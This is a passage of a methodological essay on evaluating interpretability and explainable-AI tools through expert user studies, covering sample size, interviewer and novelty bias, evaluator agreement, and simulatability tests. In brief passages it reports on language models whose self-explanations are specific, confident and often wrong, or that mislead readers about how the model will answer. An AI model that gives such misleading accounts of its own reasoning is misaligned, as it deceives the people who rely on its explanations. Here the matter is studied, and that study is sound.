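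The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The difference of 1.22 was too small for the study to detect reliably, and its 95% interval ran from 2.78 questions in favor of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favor of PatchLens. The researchers therefore did not claim that either tool was better or that the two were equally good. The result still makes it unlikely that PatchLens has an advantage of more than about a third of a question.

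One study needed 61 people to detect a difference of 2.20 questions out of 13. If scores varied as much in a study with five people per group, the smallest difference it could detect would be about six questions, or nearly half the test.

*PatchLens* is equally careful about its pilot, in which nine philosophy students gave an early version an average of 51.9 on the System Usability Scale, with individual scores from 32.5 to 75. The researchers used this result to locate problems, not to measure usability. By the same standard, Sondag and colleagues' two scores cannot establish that their system is more usable than average.

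### When interviews stop producing new themes

Researchers who analyze interviews often have no success rate to estimate, so they use a different criterion, called saturation. Under the usual definition, they can stop when further interviews no longer reveal new themes. But *Saturation in qualitative research*, by Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), identifies four approaches to the concept and finds that researchers apply it inconsistently. A paper that reports saturation should therefore explain how its authors decided they had reached it.

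*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) summarizes several attempts to determine how many interviews are enough. In a set of 60 interviews with fairly similar people about a focused topic, no new themes appeared after the twelfth interview. A study that looked for themes common to several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews. Another team proposed analyzing an initial set of interviews, for example ten, and then continuing until a fixed number of further interviews, for example three, have produced nothing new. With those numbers, a study would include at least 13 interviews, which is more than the number of participants in a typical expert study.

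This caution is needed because the same arithmetic applies as in fault-finding. If one expert in 20 has a particular objection to a tool, the chance of hearing it at least once is 14% in three interviews and still only 46% in twelve. When several interviews in a row turn up nothing new, the common views have probably come up, but rare ones may be missing.

Saturation can support a claim about the range of views among people like those interviewed, such as "these are the main difficulties that meteorologists report with this display". It does not show how common each view is or whether it is correct. If every expert misread the squares on XALIGN's heat map as effect sizes, each interview would produce the same false insight, and the researchers would reach saturation very quickly.

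### The reasons researchers give

Most researchers who test explanations on people do not explain how they chose the number of participants. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022, and 88.2% gave no justification for their sample size. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies justified theirs, even by appealing to saturation. Small samples need less justification in exploratory work, but only 5% of the studies described themselves as preliminary, pilot or exploratory.

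Peters and Carman also found that 68.2% of the papers generalized broadly, making claims about "users" or "people" with evidence only about their participants. They counted a paper if even one sentence in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion did this, however careful the rest was. One example was "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations", which they would rewrite to begin "Participants preferred". The 68.2% therefore measures what share of papers contained loose wording, and some of the broad claims may well be true.

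Peters and Carman report no evidence that quantitative papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, but this finding is less secure than the others. Papers with broad conclusions tended to have larger samples, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). When Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review, the difference became significant (p = 0.027).

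The reviewers excluded every study with five or fewer participants because they considered such samples too small for a valid study. That rule would have excluded the evaluations of XALIGN and SAEfarer, as well as the one by Sondag and colleagues. The review's percentages therefore don't show how often studies this small include a justification or a sweeping claim.

Small studies are also common in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 studies with an average of 34.5 participants, but a few large studies raise that average. Of the quantitative studies, 21 (51%) had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 acknowledged sample size as a limitation. If researchers split 16 clinicians into two equal groups, and all eight succeed with an explanation but only four succeed without one, Fisher's test gives p = 0.077, which is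 above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The reasons researchers give for their number of participants are not always good ones. Peters and Carman counted a power analysis, a rule of thumb, a shortage of money or participants, and consistency with earlier studies as justifications. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues gave two reasons for their panel of three, XALIGN's specialized nature and established practice, and both would probably have counted. XALIGN's specialized nature does explain why they could not easily find more people, but established practice is a weaker reason because the earlier researchers may not have had a reason for their own numbers.

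## Choosing and questioning experts without steering them

Adding participants reduces random error but not a bias that pushes everyone the same way. If a tool's builder demonstrates it to thirty friends instead of three, their average opinion will be more precise but no closer to the truth. Bias can enter when researchers recruit the experts, brief them, question them or analyze their answers, and readers can often find signs of it in the paper.

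### Recruiting the panel

The easiest experts to recruit are colleagues and people who have already helped with the tool. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) recruited some people who had already helped with theirs, *RAGExplorer*. The tool helps developers compare different setups of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, and see why one setup makes more errors than another. The researchers based the tool's requirements on difficulties that four experts (E1 to E4) described in a formative study. E1 and E2 then carried out the paper's two case studies, while E3 and E4 joined the final evaluation with two newcomers, E5 and E6.

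Half of the evaluators were therefore judging a solution to problems they had raised themselves. Their praise is less informative as a result, since they were likely to find the tool relevant and may have felt partly responsible for it. Their criticism is still just as informative. E4 felt "lost" among the points on the overview screen and was "confused" by the tool's definitions of failure, and someone who had never discussed the project would probably have had at least as much trouble.

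Readers can find this kind of overlap by following the participant labels through a paper. Here the labels are inconsistent. In the formative study, E1 and E2 are industry practitioners and E3 and E4 are academics, but in the evaluation E3 and E4 are the industry practitioners. Two of the original four clearly came back, but which two is unclear. If a paper has no labels, the acknowledgments may show whether the participants also advised on the design.

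Experts who are independent of the project can still lack the knowledge that a question requires. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues chose XALIGN's panel to represent both people who audit models with explanation methods and scientists who interpret predictions in their own field. This was sensible, but it meant that only the meteorological expert could say whether a pattern in the cloud data made physical sense. The relevant sample size for any particular finding is the number of participants who were qualified to judge it.

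Experience with models does not guarantee a careful reading either. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, asked 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Participants could use SHAP displays, then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model and data. Novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, and both groups were about equally confident. The gap is less than one question and could easily be due to chance, but the result gives no support to the assumption that experts read such displays more accurately.

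Novices studied the SHAP plots closely and tended to treat them as the truth about the model. Experts typically examined one representative plot, skimmed the others and relied on hypotheses they had formed from the data. Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. They also preferred the dense plots that novices disliked. A panel of experts might therefore approve of a display because it fits what they already believed, or reject a faithful one because the model it shows is bad.

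It can still be reasonable to invite acquaintances, because the researchers know they are experts. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI literacy. In interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the sessions. Self-ratings did not help identify experts, because almost everyone rated themselves highly. The researchers then recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted networks, which brought 290 responses. Of these, 108 qualified, and 23 people completed the study.

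### Briefing the experts

Experts need some introduction to an unfamiliar tool, but it can also supply their conclusions. Tian and colleagues began each session with 15 minutes on the system's background and motivation, including a live demonstration of every screen. For the next 30 minutes, the researchers guided the evaluators through the two case studies that E1 and E2 had completed. The evaluators thought aloud and were free to explore along the way. A questionnaire and interview took the last 20 minutes.

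Both case studies show the tool succeeding. In one, E2 expected the largest components to work best, but they answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while much smaller ones answered 59%. He used the tool to trace the extra errors and found a third setup that reached 60%. An evaluator who follows the same path is shown a problem and its solution without having to decide what to ask, where to look or when to stop, which is a large part of the work the tool is supposed to support. E5 remarked that the tool was very effective for an expert who wanted to "verify a conclusion I had already predicted", which fairly describes the evaluators' task.

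All four evaluators gave the highest rating to the statement that the system was easy to learn. They had just had a demonstration and a guided tour, so the rating doesn't show how a developer would manage alone. A reader can spot this problem by comparing the tasks in the evaluation with the worked examples elsewhere in the paper.

The XALIGN sessions handled this better because the walkthrough and the main tasks used different datasets, so participants couldn't repeat an answer from the walkthrough. Even then, a walkthrough may teach people which patterns the researchers find interesting.

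### Asking about one's own tool

Demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer the answer researchers hope for, are strongest when the interviewer built the tool. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured their effect in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, 200 men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. The interviewer pointed to one phone and said it used her new video player, then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

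Of the 200 men, 103 chose the video on the interviewer's phone, 41 chose the other one, and 56 said they were the same. Those with a preference favored the interviewer's by about 2.5 to 1, although the two videos did not differ.

The size of the effect varied with both the interviewer and the participants. Half of the men were auto rickshaw drivers and half were students at an elite scientific institute. The interviewers were a local graduate student and a foreign one, who needed a translator to speak to the drivers.

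| Interviewer and participants | Preferred her video | Preferred the other | Said they were the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interviewer, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Foreign interviewer, students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local interviewer, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Local interviewer, students | 24 | 14 | 12 |

The second experiment made one video visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. One student in 50 preferred it when the interviewer claimed neither video, but ten in 50 did when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. Among drivers, four in 50 preferred it when nobody claimed it, and 27 in 50 did when she said it was hers.

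Many participants gave detailed reasons. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the frame rate and resolution of the interviewer's player and said it needed only a little more work. Dell and colleagues concluded that such participants were probably sincere and had found convincing reasons for a difference that did not exist. Expert studies often support their claims with quotations, and specific, technical, enthusiastic comments can seem to come from careful observation. These students made similar comments when there was no difference to see.

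It is uncertain how far the result applies to experts interviewed by their peers. The closest match is the local graduate student interviewing other graduate students, where the ratio was only 1.7 to 1 and not statistically significant. This may not be reassuring, because 50 people is a small sample for detecting a moderate effect. Across both interviewers, students preferred the interviewer's video by 49 to 25, which is unlikely to be chance. Experts may be less swayed than students if they are more used to criticizing each other's work. But the students were strangers with nothing to lose, whereas a colleague may want to stay on good terms with the tool's builder. Rivalry could instead make a colleague's answers more critical.

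How easily experts are swayed probably depends more on what they are judging than on their status. Most students still picked the better video when they could see a difference, and they were easiest to sway when they could not. An unfaithful heat map may look just like a faithful one, so experts might resist pressure on whether a menu is confusing but give way on whether an explanation is right. Dell and colleagues did not test this, and their ratio of 2.5 should not be used to correct an expert panel's ratings.

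The wording of a questionnaire can add to the bias, because some people tend to agree with any statement. All eight statements in the RAGExplorer questionnaire were favorable, such as "I will use this system again", so this tendency could only raise the scores. Of the 32 answers, 22 were "strongly agree", eight were "agree" and two were neutral. Everyone agreed or strongly agreed that the design was easy to understand, including E4, who had found its definitions confusing. When ratings and comments conflict, the comments are usually better evidence, because describing a specific difficulty takes more effort than ticking a box.

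### Calling a tool new

The interviewers in Bangalore described the player as both theirs and new, so the experiment could not separate loyalty to the interviewer from a preference for new things. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock tested novelty by itself in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (2026). They gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as color or font, and in whether they were labeled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which item got which label and which came first.

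Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labeled "new". Participants rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it had that label. Performance changed less consistently, and only in errors. People missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard. People who were more at ease with technology still showed the bias in their judgments.

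This is a good reason to measure what experts can do with a tool as well as what they think of it. Performance can still be biased, because people may try harder with a tool they believe is better. This problem is almost unavoidable in expert studies of interpretability tools, since the tool is usually new and the participants know it. Comparisons with an older tool have the same problem unless the researchers hide which tool is which.

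### Turning recordings into findings

People who analyze the same sessions interpret the experts' words and actions differently, which is known as the evaluator effect. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which four evaluators watched the same recordings and only 20% of the problems were found by all four, comes from Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*. Each evaluator also chose the ten problems they considered most severe, and no problem appeared on all four lists. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a shorter account of the experiment, adds that the evaluators did better on severe problems, 41% of which were found by all four and 22% by only one.

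The percentage that all the evaluators find tends to fall as researchers add evaluators, so later work usually compares them in pairs. The measure, called any-two agreement, is

problems both evaluators found ÷ problems either evaluator found,

averaged over every pair. If one evaluator lists 14 problems and another lists 17, with 10 in common, they have listed 21 different problems between them and their agreement is 10/21, or 48%.

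In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 such results and found a median of 27%. Many of those studies let evaluators use different methods, tasks or users. Where everyone watched the same users, the median was 59%. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues later added two results of about 30% and reported that the average had dropped from 59% to 48%. The drop is smaller than it looks, because the 59% was a median and the 48% is a mean, and the mean of the earlier results was only a little over 50%. In their own experiment, four researchers watched 16 people book a flight and reached 41%.

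Even experienced evaluators disagree about which problems a user test reveals and how serious they are. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analyzed recordings of five users. On average, each reported about a third of the problems their group found in total. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% to 30% were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

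All of these figures depend on someone deciding when two descriptions refer to the same problem. "The colors are confusing" and "she thought red meant danger" might be one problem or two. Sauro and colleagues reduced 119 entries to 38 problems by merging duplicates and removing suggestions and other entries they did not count as problems. Keeping the suggestions and observations would have lowered agreement from 41% to about 36%.

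Hornbæk and Frøkjær examined this objection in a study of 50 novice evaluators. They had individuals, teams and ten independent experts match the same set of problems. Each kind of matching gave a similar level of agreement between evaluators, but the matchers disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike. Hornbæk and Frøkjær therefore doubt that a correct matching exists. Their result makes any exact percentage hard to defend, but gives little reason to think that better matching would eliminate the disagreement between evaluators.

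Evaluators who analyze tests they designed may also favor what they already thought. *Discourse Variations Between Usability Tests and Usability Reports* followed a team of fairly inexperienced designers who were rewriting a guide for the United States Postal Service, testing it on users, and reporting the results to each other. Two independent raters compared the reports on three sessions with the recordings. Of 31 reported findings, nine misrepresented what had happened and five had no basis in the session. One designer reported that a user liked a chart. The user had said so at first, but then found the chart confusing and could not complete the task with it, so even an accurate quotation can mislead. No designer reported a finding that contradicted an opinion they had expressed before the test. The comparison covered only three sessions and short spoken reports, so these proportions may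 not apply elsewhere.

Papers on interpretability tools face the same risk when the builders select the quotations. Readers should check who analyzed the recordings, whether they worked separately and how they handled disagreements. *RAGExplorer* reports in its evaluation section that the researchers recorded every session, but not how many people analyzed the recordings. Naqvi and colleagues describe their analysis in more detail. Three researchers coded all 23 transcripts independently and restored the labels "expert" and "novice" only afterwards, so their expectations about each group were less likely to influence the coding. They did not calculate agreement between coders, arguing that their codes were a means of developing themes, not fixed categories. This position is common in qualitative research, but it leaves readers without a measure of how consistently the researchers coded the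 transcripts.

When the categories are fixed, researchers can measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged explanations of the same 40 SAE features. Their kappa was 0.83 on whether an explanation was plausible, but 0.58 on a second labeling question. Agreement can be even lower among experts using a tool. In *DECODE* (2026), kappas among three experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, mainly because some were stricter than others. A high kappa shows only that people apply the categories in the same way, and they may still make the same mistakes.

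### Remedies and their costs

Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from any particular design. In their study, 47 of 50 students picked the better video when the interviewer claimed neither, which suggests that this works. An outside interviewer costs money and has to learn the tool and the model well enough to notice when an expert misreads something. It is cheaper to have the builder give the introduction and leave before the questions start. Interviewers can also ask for facts instead of opinions, such as which input the expert would change to reverse a prediction. At the end, they can ask what the participant thinks the researchers hoped to find, which may reveal a bias but won't remove it.

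To address both loyalty and novelty, researchers can show experts two tools labeled A and B, vary the order and not reveal which one they built. This requires a second tool that looks equally finished and takes roughly twice as much of each expert's time. Removing the names may not be enough, however. In *AI Prototyper* (2026), ten practitioners rated anonymized designs for app screens, some made with an AI tool and some without. The AI-assisted designs averaged 7.6 out of 9 for meeting the requirements, against 4.8 for the others, but some of the manual designs may have been unfinished drafts, which could have lowered their scores. Specialists may also recognize a tool from its appearance.

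Unguided tasks show whether experts can find something without help. But some experts will get stuck, others will never open the part of the tool the researchers most want to test, and the sessions will be harder to compare because everyone does something different. A compromise is to teach the tool on one dataset, set the questions on another, and record every hint the researcher gives. Sessions will take longer this way, and researchers must be willing to publish the failures.

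Independent coding may take less time than researchers expect. The two raters who checked the postal designers' reports each needed 1.25 to 1.55 times the length of the recordings. Each of the four RAGExplorer evaluators spent 50 minutes on the tasks, questionnaire and interview, so at that rate one coder would need four to five hours for all four sessions. Developing themes from scratch would take longer, and coders from outside the project would first have to learn enough about the subject to understand the experts.

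## Measuring whether experts' conclusions are correct

An expert who speaks candidly about a tool can still be wrong about the model. To find out whether she is right, researchers have to ask her questions with verifiable answers and check what she says. They commonly use six kinds of measure, and only the last three involve answers that can be verified.

| Measure | What it measures | How a misleading tool could score well |
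|---|---|---|
| Usability and satisfaction scales | How easy and pleasant the software is to use | The screen is clear, and the scales don't ask whether it is true |
| Stated trust and confidence | How sure people feel about the tool or their answers | The display looks plausible or technical, so people feel sure |
| Number of insights | How many observations people make | False observations count as much as true ones |
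| Comprehension questions | Whether people can read the display | People correctly read a display that is wrong |
| Prediction of the model's behavior on changed inputs | Whether people know how the model responds to a change | The cases are easy to predict anyway, or a wrong reason gives the right prediction |
| Success at a real task | Whether people's decisions turn out well | People succeed through their own knowledge or an AI's good advice |

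### Data scientists and faulty data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) used several of these measures on people who build models for a living. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their everyday work, then built those problems into a test for 11 others. The 11 worked with US census records, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and an interpretability tool. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up separate curves for each input that people can inspect individually.

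| Problem | What participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners, which made predictions spike at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
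| Outdated data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little to go on | A request to improve the model on the basis of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, as noticing a problem. Even so, the average participant noticed only two or three of the six problems. That average overstates how much participants noticed on their own, because the questions pointed to the two problems that most people noticed. The other four were in the data, and the 11 participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible cases.

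Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the spike at age 38, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the age data, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence rating. But the two were likely to agree, since the model had learned from the same faulty data. Several participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

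The model had learned the false spike, and the tools showed it accurately. People can therefore draw wrong conclusions from a faithful display, and a study that checks only whether the display is faithful would miss those errors.

Kaur and colleagues also tested unfaithful displays in a survey of 197 data scientists. About half the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were that the explanations were reasonable, how ready they thought the model was for deployment, or how often they voiced suspicions. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy.

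People also read the manipulated charts about as accurately as the real ones. They had to say, for example, which input was the third most important according to the explanation, and anyone can answer that correctly from a false chart. This is the main weakness of comprehension questions, including the ones ELIA's students answered so well.

Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the axis that showed the scores on charts explaining a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Still, participants who felt more confident in their understanding tended to do better on the reading questions (r = 0.49).

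### The same task with and without tools

The 2020 study had no group working without a tool, so it could not show whether the tools made people less careful. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added such a group. The study divided 119 machine learning practitioners into five groups and gave them census data modified to include two of the earlier faults. One group had a programming notebook with a model but no ready-made explanations. Two groups had static charts, from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards made by Microsoft and Google. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

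The group without tools got 59% right. The four groups with tools got 41% to 44%, barely above the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The groups with tools spent an average of three to five minutes on the questions, compared with almost 20 minutes for the group without tools. The researchers attribute the result to "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

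The group without tools could still get explanations, but had to make an effort to get them. Optional hints supplied code for some charts and a link to a module that explains single predictions. The experiment therefore suggests that ready-made explanations lead people to stop thinking too early, but it doesn't show that people are better off with no explanation.

It also gives a reason to be wary of good ratings. People who found their setup more usable put in less effort and used fewer hints. People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident (r = −0.25). This second correlation is weak, comes from an unplanned analysis, and may partly reflect the difference between the cautious group without tools and everyone else. Even so, experts who found a tool easy to use and felt sure of their conclusions might have stopped checking them.

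### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to say what it will do when part of the input changes. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, and a common test of it has five steps:

1. Show a person an input and the model's output.
2. Change the input and ask what the model will do now.
3. Show the explanation of the original output.
4. Ask for the prediction again.
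5. Run the model on the changed input and score both predictions.

The difference between the two scores is the benefit of the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design to exclude what the person could have worked out without the explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out several precautions for such tests. The explained cases must differ from the test cases, or the explanation may give away the answer. People must predict the model's output for every case, so that a method can't look good by covering only a few. Half the test cases should be ones the model gets wrong. This last precaution matters most for experts, because a meteorologist could predict an accurate weather model's output just by knowing the weather, and would seem to understand the model without having learned anything about it.

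With these precautions, few explanations helped. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics, using movie reviews and census data. LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the census data. A method that compares each case to a similar known one raised it by about 10 points on changed inputs. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not seem to predict how much it helped them. They gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not clearly help with either kind of data.

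The same idea works for explanations in words. If a language model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, people will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used such expectations to define an explanation's precision:

precision = expectations that match the model's answers ÷ cases in which the explanation implies an answer.

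If an explanation implies answers to ten related questions and the model gives the implied answer to eight, the explanation's precision is 80%. Chen and colleagues found roughly that precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled people about how GPT-4 would answer the related question. Across the study, precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

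A vague or narrow explanation can be precise because it implies very little, so the researchers also measured generality, the variety of questions that the explanation implies an answer to. No one can predict a whole summary word for word, so for open-ended tasks *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) tests whether the model's output falls within the range that a reader would expect.

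The result can depend on the choice of test questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. The researchers created the follow-ups in seven ways, and people's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% across the seven. The effect of adding explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6.

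Overall, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth describe the explanations as consistently improving accuracy, but the improvement for people was tiny and could be due to chance. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, so measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look very successful.

Some of that confidence may come from having any explanation to read. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of electricity forecasts. The method that produced them from SHAP scores had earlier generated texts rated 4 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they did raise confidence. A comparison with placebo text showed that this increase came from the presence of text, regardless of its content. The readers were language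 models, so this is only indirect evidence about people, but the paper cites work by Shymanski and colleagues in which human users found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found more favorable results. Across seven domains, observers predicted language models' behavior better with the models' explanations of their own answers than without any explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak AI readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

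People can score well on a prediction test even when the explanation they rely on is false. For example, a tool might show postcode as the basis for a credit model's decisions when the model relies on income. If income and postcode change together in the test cases, people who believe the tool will predict the model's decisions correctly. Only cases that change one without the other will expose the mistake, so researchers have to think of the rival explanation before they write the test.

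### Predicting an AI's decision and making one's own

People who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two abilities using a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. The AI was correct on 18 of the 24 plates.

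In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an easier substitute for the real task. They saw each plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's advice with explanations, 19 had advice alone, and 18 had no AI.

Both experiments compared two kinds of explanation. The first kind showed four plates that the AI classified as similar, leaving people to work out the pattern. The second kind listed the main ingredients that the AI recognized. Each person who received explanations saw both kinds.

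| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the food themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with both | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% with similar plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar plates, 48% with ingredients |

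Trust and preference reversed between the two tasks. Accuracy on the proxy task did not indicate that either explanation would work better. When people made the real decision, similar plates helped them catch the AI's mistakes, but most people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Participants doing the proxy task happened to prefer the explanation that later worked better. But nobody could have known this without running the second experiment, and participants doing the real task preferred the other explanation.

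The difference in accuracy appeared only when the AI was wrong. A study with few AI errors, or one that reported only overall accuracy, would not have shown it. Overall accuracy can also make a tool look more useful than it is. People with advice and explanations got 74% right, compared with 46% for people with no AI. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 75% right.

The researchers suspect that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a real decision can skip them. In a further study, 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, which suggests that thinking aloud also makes people more attentive. The finding is tentative because the sample was small and mostly graduate students, but it is a concern for expert studies, many of which rely on think-aloud sessions.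 An expert may use a tool more carefully with a researcher listening than she would alone.

The participants in the two main experiments were online workers judging food for a few minutes, and specialists may behave differently with a tool they need for their work. Prediction tests are still useful because they can show whether people have learned how a model behaves, which is often what an interpretability tool is for. But to support a claim that a tool improves decisions, researchers have to measure the decisions.

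### Rating and counting insights

Fixed questions suit a tool with a narrow purpose. But many interpretability tools are for exploration, where the most valuable finding may be one that nobody thought to ask about. Insight-based evaluation is meant to capture such findings. Experts explore freely, and evaluators count, classify and rate the experts' observations.

Assor and Fekete (2025), in *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools*, designed such an evaluation for ParcoursVis, which displays the paths of millions of patients through medical care. Its users' insights are about patient data because ParcoursVis is not an interpretability tool, but the method would work the same way for insights about a model.

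In the first session, doctors and nurses explore emergency department records for 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Each of them then rewords the insights together with the experimenter and rates every one for:

- confidence that it is valid;
- value to their field, from 1 for a trivial observation to 5 for one that generates a hypothesis;
- actionability, meaning how far it could lead to a decision or a change in practice.

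In a later session, two senior emergency physicians who did not take part in the first session independently judge the insights, including whether they are correct. The participants also assess each other's insights, with the names removed.

Assor and Fekete have so far piloted only the first session, with two emergency physicians. They report no ratings, and the correctness review had not begun. But the pilot showed how a false insight could receive excellent ratings. In an earlier usability study, participants had noticed that patients stayed in certain critical-care rooms for much longer than hospital guidelines intended. That may well be true, but the researchers learned during the pilot that each hospital used and labeled its zones differently. If a hospital had used one of those labels for an ordinary ward, the participants would have misinterpreted the long stays there.

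A doctor who made that error could still be confident, because the pattern is plain on the screen. She could rate the insight's value at 5 because it suggests that the department has a serious bottleneck, and call it actionable because the hospital could move staff or beds. Value and actionability depend on what would follow if the insight were true, so a false insight can score higher than a true one. For example, the finding that a medical model relies on a patient's postcode would be rated more valuable and more urgent to act on than the finding that it relies on blood pressure, even if the postcode finding were false.

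Counting insights has the same weakness, since a display full of accidental patterns gives people more to remark on. The independent review is therefore the most important part of the method, but it works only if the reviewers check the insights against evidence. Two physicians who shared the doctor's assumption about the labels would probably approve her conclusion. Reviewers should test an insight about a model on the model itself. If an expert using XALIGN concludes that low temperatures push the forest towards "model only", researchers can lower the temperature in a set of events and see whether the predictions change. They can then report how many insights were true, false and untestable.

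### What ratings are good for

Opinions still matter, because a tool that nobody will use has no effect, however faithful it is. One doctor reported spending hours with ParcoursVis and compared it to a video game, which is evidence that people may explore with it voluntarily. Poor ratings can also explain poor results. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people found the interactive dashboards burdensome and answered no more accurately than people with static charts.

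Ratings are more informative after people have done real work with more than one design. In *Tensions between Preference and Performance*, Knoll, Koesten and colleagues (2024) developed displays of brain activity for medical researchers. Three of the four experts who saw early sketches ranked a novel circular design first. The team then built working versions of that design and a plainer one with bar charts, and asked four experts and 12 laypeople to complete four tasks with each.

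All four experts still found the circular design more attractive, but three now preferred the bar charts overall, as did eight of the laypeople. The experts completed the tasks in an average of 5.5 minutes with the bar charts and 8.8 with the circles. They also gave the bar charts a higher usability score, 84 compared with 74 for the circles. These figures are rough because there were only four experts, though the laypeople's results point the same way. Usability scores can therefore reflect how well people perform, at least when the task is to read values off a screen. The experts had struggled with the circles themselves, but they would not have struggled in the same way with a display that was easy to read and wrong about the model.

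Buçinca and colleagues recommend using subjective measures to complement performance measures. The easiest way is to collect both for the same answer. When an expert predicts what the model will do, she can also say how sure she is, and researchers can count how often she was sure but wrong. Researchers should report satisfaction scores alongside the share of conclusions that were correct. If experts say they would use a tool again, researchers can leave it installed and check the usage log a month later.

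## Comparing the tool with doing without it

An expert who reaches a correct conclusion while using a tool may have reached it without the tool's help. A meteorologist may have expected temperature to matter before she opened XALIGN, and an engineer may work out why a model fails just by reading some of its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to compare how people do with and without the tool, and the result depends on what people have instead of it.

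### What to compare the tool with

| What the tool is compared with | What a better result with the tool would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
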